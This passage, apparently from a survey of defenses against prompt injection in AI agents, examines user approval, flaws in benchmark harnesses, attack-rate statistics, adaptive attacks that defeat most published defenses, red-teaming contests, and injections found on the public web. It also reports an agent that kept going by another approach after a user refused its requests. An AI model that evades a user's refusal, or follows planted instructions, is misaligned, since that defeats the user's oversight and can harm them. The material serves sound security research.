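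The case against approval is that it can make users responsible for decisions they can't judge. Few people can tell from a command whether a script will steal their files. If they approve it, the log records their consent, and the developer can treat the loss as the user's mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Approval can also feel more protective than it is, since all three of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control.

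"Do you want to pay this company $900?" is a question about the user's intention, while answering "Is this command safe?" requires a security analysis. Fixed rules and sandboxes are better suited to judging whether a command is safe, with approval reserved for consequential choices that the user understands.

People can also supervise an agent at other times. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent, monitored it and reviewed the results. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The gap suggests they consider plans more carefully, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Approving a plan protects users only if software holds the agent to it, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

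A refusal also needs to cover other ways of doing the same thing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. If a user refuses to let the agent email a contract to a stranger, the mediator should also prevent the agent from uploading the contract to a public link or sending it through a script.

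## What measured attack rates show

Most of the defenses described so far have a reported attack success rate. This rate depends on whether the planted text reached the agent, what the testers counted as a success and how hard the attackers tried. If the testers get any of these wrong, the rate can look plausible but be a poor measure of the defense.

### Four defects in a test harness

Shaw audited a benchmark with 43 injection attacks, along with its test harness, the software that runs an agent through each scenario and scores the result. He found four defects, none of which produced an obviously wrong number.

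Of the 43 attacks, 39 never reached the agent. Each scenario described where to plant the attack text, but the harness recognized only four exact descriptions. If a scenario used any other wording, the harness planted nothing, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack trial.

The harness also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of the arguments it passed. In Shaw's vendor checklist example, the user's task and the attack both use the database query tool, so an agent that ignored the planted text and only checked the vendors would count as compromised.

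The false-block rate, meant to show how often a defense refused legitimate actions, included failures the defense did not cause. All the scenarios shared a few emails, a few files and one table, so some legitimate tasks required files that didn't exist. The harness counted the resulting errors as false blocks, and it reported a high false-block rate even for an agent with no defense.

Finally, the harness saved only overall percentages, without traces (records of each run's tool calls, arguments and results), so nobody could recalculate the figures, and Shaw had to find the other defects by comparing the source code with the data.

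He then wrote a new harness. It refuses to start if it can't place the planted text, gives each scenario its own files and data, and saves a trace of every run. It calculates the attack success rate as:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ G_s(C_s)

Here N is the number of attack scenarios, and C_s is the set of tool calls the agent executed in scenario s. G_s equals 1 if those calls used the tools and arguments the attacker needed, and 0 otherwise. In the vendor example, G_s equals 1 only if the agent sent an email to the attacker's domain.

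Shaw scored the same 258 attack runs from the new harness twice, once by tool name and once by arguments. The rate was 21.7% by tool name and 1.2% by arguments, so the old tool-name rule had misclassified 53 runs. The 1.2% combines results from two models and, judging by the number of runs, several defenses, so it is not the rate for any one system.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the largest correction. Its attack success rate was 62.8% in the original harness, but none of the 43 attacks succeeded in the new one, even though the model read the planted text in 41 of them. Another small model, Gemma 4 12B, was reputed to be unable to use tools, but it made valid calls in all ten of Shaw's simple tests. A third, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, made no valid calls. Shaw treats its security as unmeasurable because an agent must be able to act to carry out an attack.

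This single-author preprint covers one benchmark with five tools and simulated data, so it doesn't establish how common the same defects are elsewhere.

### One success in 43 attacks

Shaw also used the new harness to test a more capable model, gpt-5.6-terra, on 43 attacks and 52 legitimate tasks. The 95% interval in the table is the range of underlying attack rates that fit the result reasonably well.

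| Defense | Successful attacks | 95% interval | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 43 | 0.4–12.1% | 7.7% |
| Fixed rules for arguments | 1 of 43 | 0.4–12.1% | 5.8% |
| Tools limited by the user's intent | 0 of 43 | 0–8.2% | 5.8% |
| Judge model | 1 of 43 | 0.4–12.1% | 11.5% |

Limiting the tools appears to be the best defense, but the difference is a single successful attack. If the limit had no effect, that success would be equally likely to fall in either group of 43 runs, and the result would be this lopsided either way. The statistical test Shaw used therefore gives p = 1.0, meaning no evidence of a difference.

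The test set was too small to distinguish these defenses. Shaw calculates that an 80% chance of detecting even a fall from 60% to 35% would require 62 attacks per group. Much larger samples are needed when the undefended rate is already about 2%.

The judge's false-block rate is just as uncertain. The percentages come from six failed tasks with the judge and four without a defense. If the judge had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two tasks about three-quarters of the time.

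The 7.7% for the undefended agent can't represent false blocks, for the reason Shaw gives when he criticizes the original harness. His formula counts a legitimate task as falsely blocked whenever the agent doesn't use every required tool, whatever the cause. It also checks only the tools' names, so an agent could use them all and still do the task badly.

#### The judge's confidence

The judge model gave each verdict a confidence score. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the calls it flags with 90% confidence are harmful. Shaw examined 367 decisions and found that the judge blocked 6% of legitimate calls but allowed the only harmful one. Almost none of the calls it flagged with high confidence were harmful.

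A judge could still be useful with a different blocking threshold. The AUC helps assess this by measuring the probability that the judge rates a random harmful call as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and this judge scored 0.63. With only one harmful call in the data, this means the judge rated that call as more suspicious than roughly 63% of the legitimate ones. A threshold low enough to catch it would also have blocked about 37% of legitimate calls.

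One harmful call is too little evidence to conclude that the judge performs poorly. Shaw advises deciding how many false blocks are acceptable and setting the threshold accordingly, instead of comparing judges at their default settings.

### AgentDojo and joint scoring

Shaw credits his basic measures to *AgentDojo* (2024), which scored security and usefulness together. The benchmark started with 629 security tests, and a later version has 949. *SecOPD* (2026) describes the benchmark's three scores: utility (task success without an attack), utility under attack (the share of user tasks the agent completes when its data contains planted text) and attack success rate.

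A defense that blocked every tool call would appear perfect if only the third score were reported. The third score cannot be inferred from the second, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

AgentDojo scores most outcomes with ordinary software rather than with another model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the software inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to check, for instance, whether an email was sent or money was moved.

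The benchmark itself has defects. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the payment details in the file. Even an agent that resists the attack can't complete the task, so the benchmark understates how useful the agent is.

A low attack rate can also result from inaction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, but the traces showed that it often put off payments when the request lacked details. The researchers added a prompt telling the agent to act without asking for clarification, so they could measure its resistance to the planted text.

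Researchers also have to decide whether to count attacks the agent never encounters. Anthropic leaves them out of its browser results. *MetaPI* (2026) reports one rate that includes them and another that excludes those confirmed not to have reached the agent. The first is closer to the risk of using the whole system, and the second isolates how the agent responds to planted text.

#### Attacks that a benchmark leaves out

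Even a sound harness can measure only the attacks in its test set. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases that tamper with different parts of a task, such as the agent's goal, its decision rules or the information it observes. Without a defense, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded across five models.

A defense that detects and removes planted text reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4%. Attacks on what the agent observed still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and attacks on its record of the task's state succeeded 12.1% of the time. Restricting the agent's tools barely helped, with an overall attack success rate of 15.4%, because most of the attacks used the expected tools and changed only the values. These attacks closely resemble the data injections and within-tool attacks described earlier, and a benchmark that tests only new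 commands would miss them.

Measured attack rates also depend on what the defense is given. IntentFlow, for example, achieved its main results using correct labels that it would have to infer in ordinary use.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack uses text written before the test, often for an older model or a different defense. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and revises the text after each failure. Developers can adjust a defense until it stops every fixed attack in a benchmark, but real attackers can write new ones.

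In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defenses, the papers describing them had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used several automated methods that propose attacks, score the results and use the scores to produce better attacks. It also ran an online contest with more than 500 people. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

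AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defenses that add markers or reminders to the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

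One defense, MELON, resembles a mediator. It runs the agent again without the user's real request and blocks any tool call that appears in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

On a subset of the tests, the human participants collectively succeeded in all cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

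These attackers had large computing budgets, and the search software received the detectors' confidence scores. A stranger sending an email may lack both advantages. None of the 12 defenses was CaMeL or a similar system. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested adaptive attacks on five models and found that fixed benchmarks often greatly overstated protection, but some defenses, especially those built into the design of the system, still provided protection. Attacks were considerably more successful when the user's request was vague. A vague request also makes it harder for a mediator to determine what the user authorized.

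#### Newer models

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect of adaptation on recent browser agents. It tested seven models on 1,024 tasks each, starting with a fixed injection and allowing up to 64 attempts. The table shows five of the models. The last column covers only attacks meant to change something in an application, not those meant to alter the agent's answer.

| Model | Fixed injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, changes to an application |
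|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The fixed test alone would have ranked the models badly. On that test, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 had nearly the same attack rates, and both appeared safer than Sonnet 5. After the attacks were adapted, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant by a wide margin.

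*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reached a similar conclusion with a stronger automated attacker, which used teams of agents that share notes while searching for a successful injection. In each of 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to make a model issue a tool call unrelated to the user's task. An attack succeeded only if the model called the intended tool with almost exactly the intended arguments. The attackers could reliably manipulate models that had appeared robust in public tests, and every model became less resistant as the attacking model improved.

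Most of these target calls were harmless, so the test leaves out any protection from a model's reluctance to do damage. The team also switched off the defenses outside the Gemini models. The results therefore measure whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether a complete product would let an attacker steal data.

### Two public contests

Public red-teaming contests, in which people try to break a system with its developer's consent, test a wider range of ideas than one research team can. The security company Gray Swan ran two large ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the other.

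| | 2025 contest | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The similar rates in the last row are a coincidence. In the 2025 contest, participants could attack as the agent's own user or plant text in its data. Planted text worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made as the user. The later contest covered only planted text, and nearly every scenario required the agent to hide the attack in its final answer.

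In a 2025 competition, participants got every model to break every type of rule they targeted. The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks. A single query broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already succeeded before, so they were much stronger than an average attempt.

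The share of attempts that succeeded in the later contest ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks completed in one turn, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually have less information.

The 0.5% average covers all attempts, including beginners' mistakes and early drafts. When the team reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so an attacker who has found a working attack has a much better chance than 0.5%. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so an attacker could develop an attack against one model and use it against another.

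Developers have since improved their models. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from the contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, those attacks are now a fixed test and have the same limitation as any other fixed test.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

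P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1% chance and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

A small test with no successes can't rule out a low success rate. By the same formula, if the true rate were 1%, a test of 43 attacks would still have no successes about 65% of the time. Testers need about 300 attacks without a success to reject a 1% rate with 95% confidence, and the result applies only to attacks like the ones they tried. LivePI reported no successes against its defense in 169 cases, fewer than the 300 needed.

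Attempts are often not independent. Resending the same text helps an attacker less than sending new text, while learning from each failure can improve the odds. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested this on a small open model with 174 prompts, each tried twice, and found the attempts close to independent. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6%, falling to 93.6% if the attacker only resent the same prompt. The researchers had not kept the raw results and reconstructed the counts from percentages, so nobody can fully check this analysis.

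Some tasks are also much harder to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios and broke 13 of them. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 30.

The *BrowseSafe++* results depart from the formula in both directions. If the fixed-injection rate were the chance of success per attempt, attacks would succeed on 27% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 73% for Sonnet 5 after 64 attempts. The actual rates were 65% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Sonnet 5. An average rate from a fixed test is therefore a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker can achieve, even with the correct formula.

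Another way to measure resistance is to count the attempts an attacker needs. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to manipulate an email assistant, found that successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first getting past a text classifier, compared with 506 for a judge model, though the numbers varied enormously between teams. The judge slowed attacks without preventing them. That delay is useful if the defender can notice and stop repeated attempts.

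Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because the attacker needs only one to succeed. This argument is persuasive for a public service that anyone can probe thousands of times. It is less convincing for a company mailbox that blocks a sender after the first suspicious message, as long as the attacker can't practise on a copy of the same agent elsewhere.

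### Attempts found outside the laboratory

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. It searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. Software first looked for common injection phrases, then Gemini classified the apparent intent, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

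Many of the remaining texts were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI agents to stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the user's files. Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to work and found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages this was, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for known phrases would miss unusual wording and most data injections.

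Criminals have also begun to advertise tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report from an email security vendor, describes subscriptions offered on underground forums from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted text. Proofpoint examined samples, but doubted whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files as intended.

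Proofpoint acknowledges that most reports of prompt injection still come from research and speculation, and that it has seen little criminal use. It suggests that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Its one concrete example from outside the forums is a scam page found by the research group Unit 42. The page contained planted text meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

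Google and Proofpoint both found attempted attacks or preparations for them, but neither reported a confirmed case of an agent following planted text and harming its user. Such harm may still have occurred, since a successful theft may leave only ordinary, authorized calls in the log. No one can estimate the number of victims by combining these findings with laboratory success rates, because Google didn't measure how many agents read the pages it found and Proofpoint didn't establish how many people bought or used the tools.
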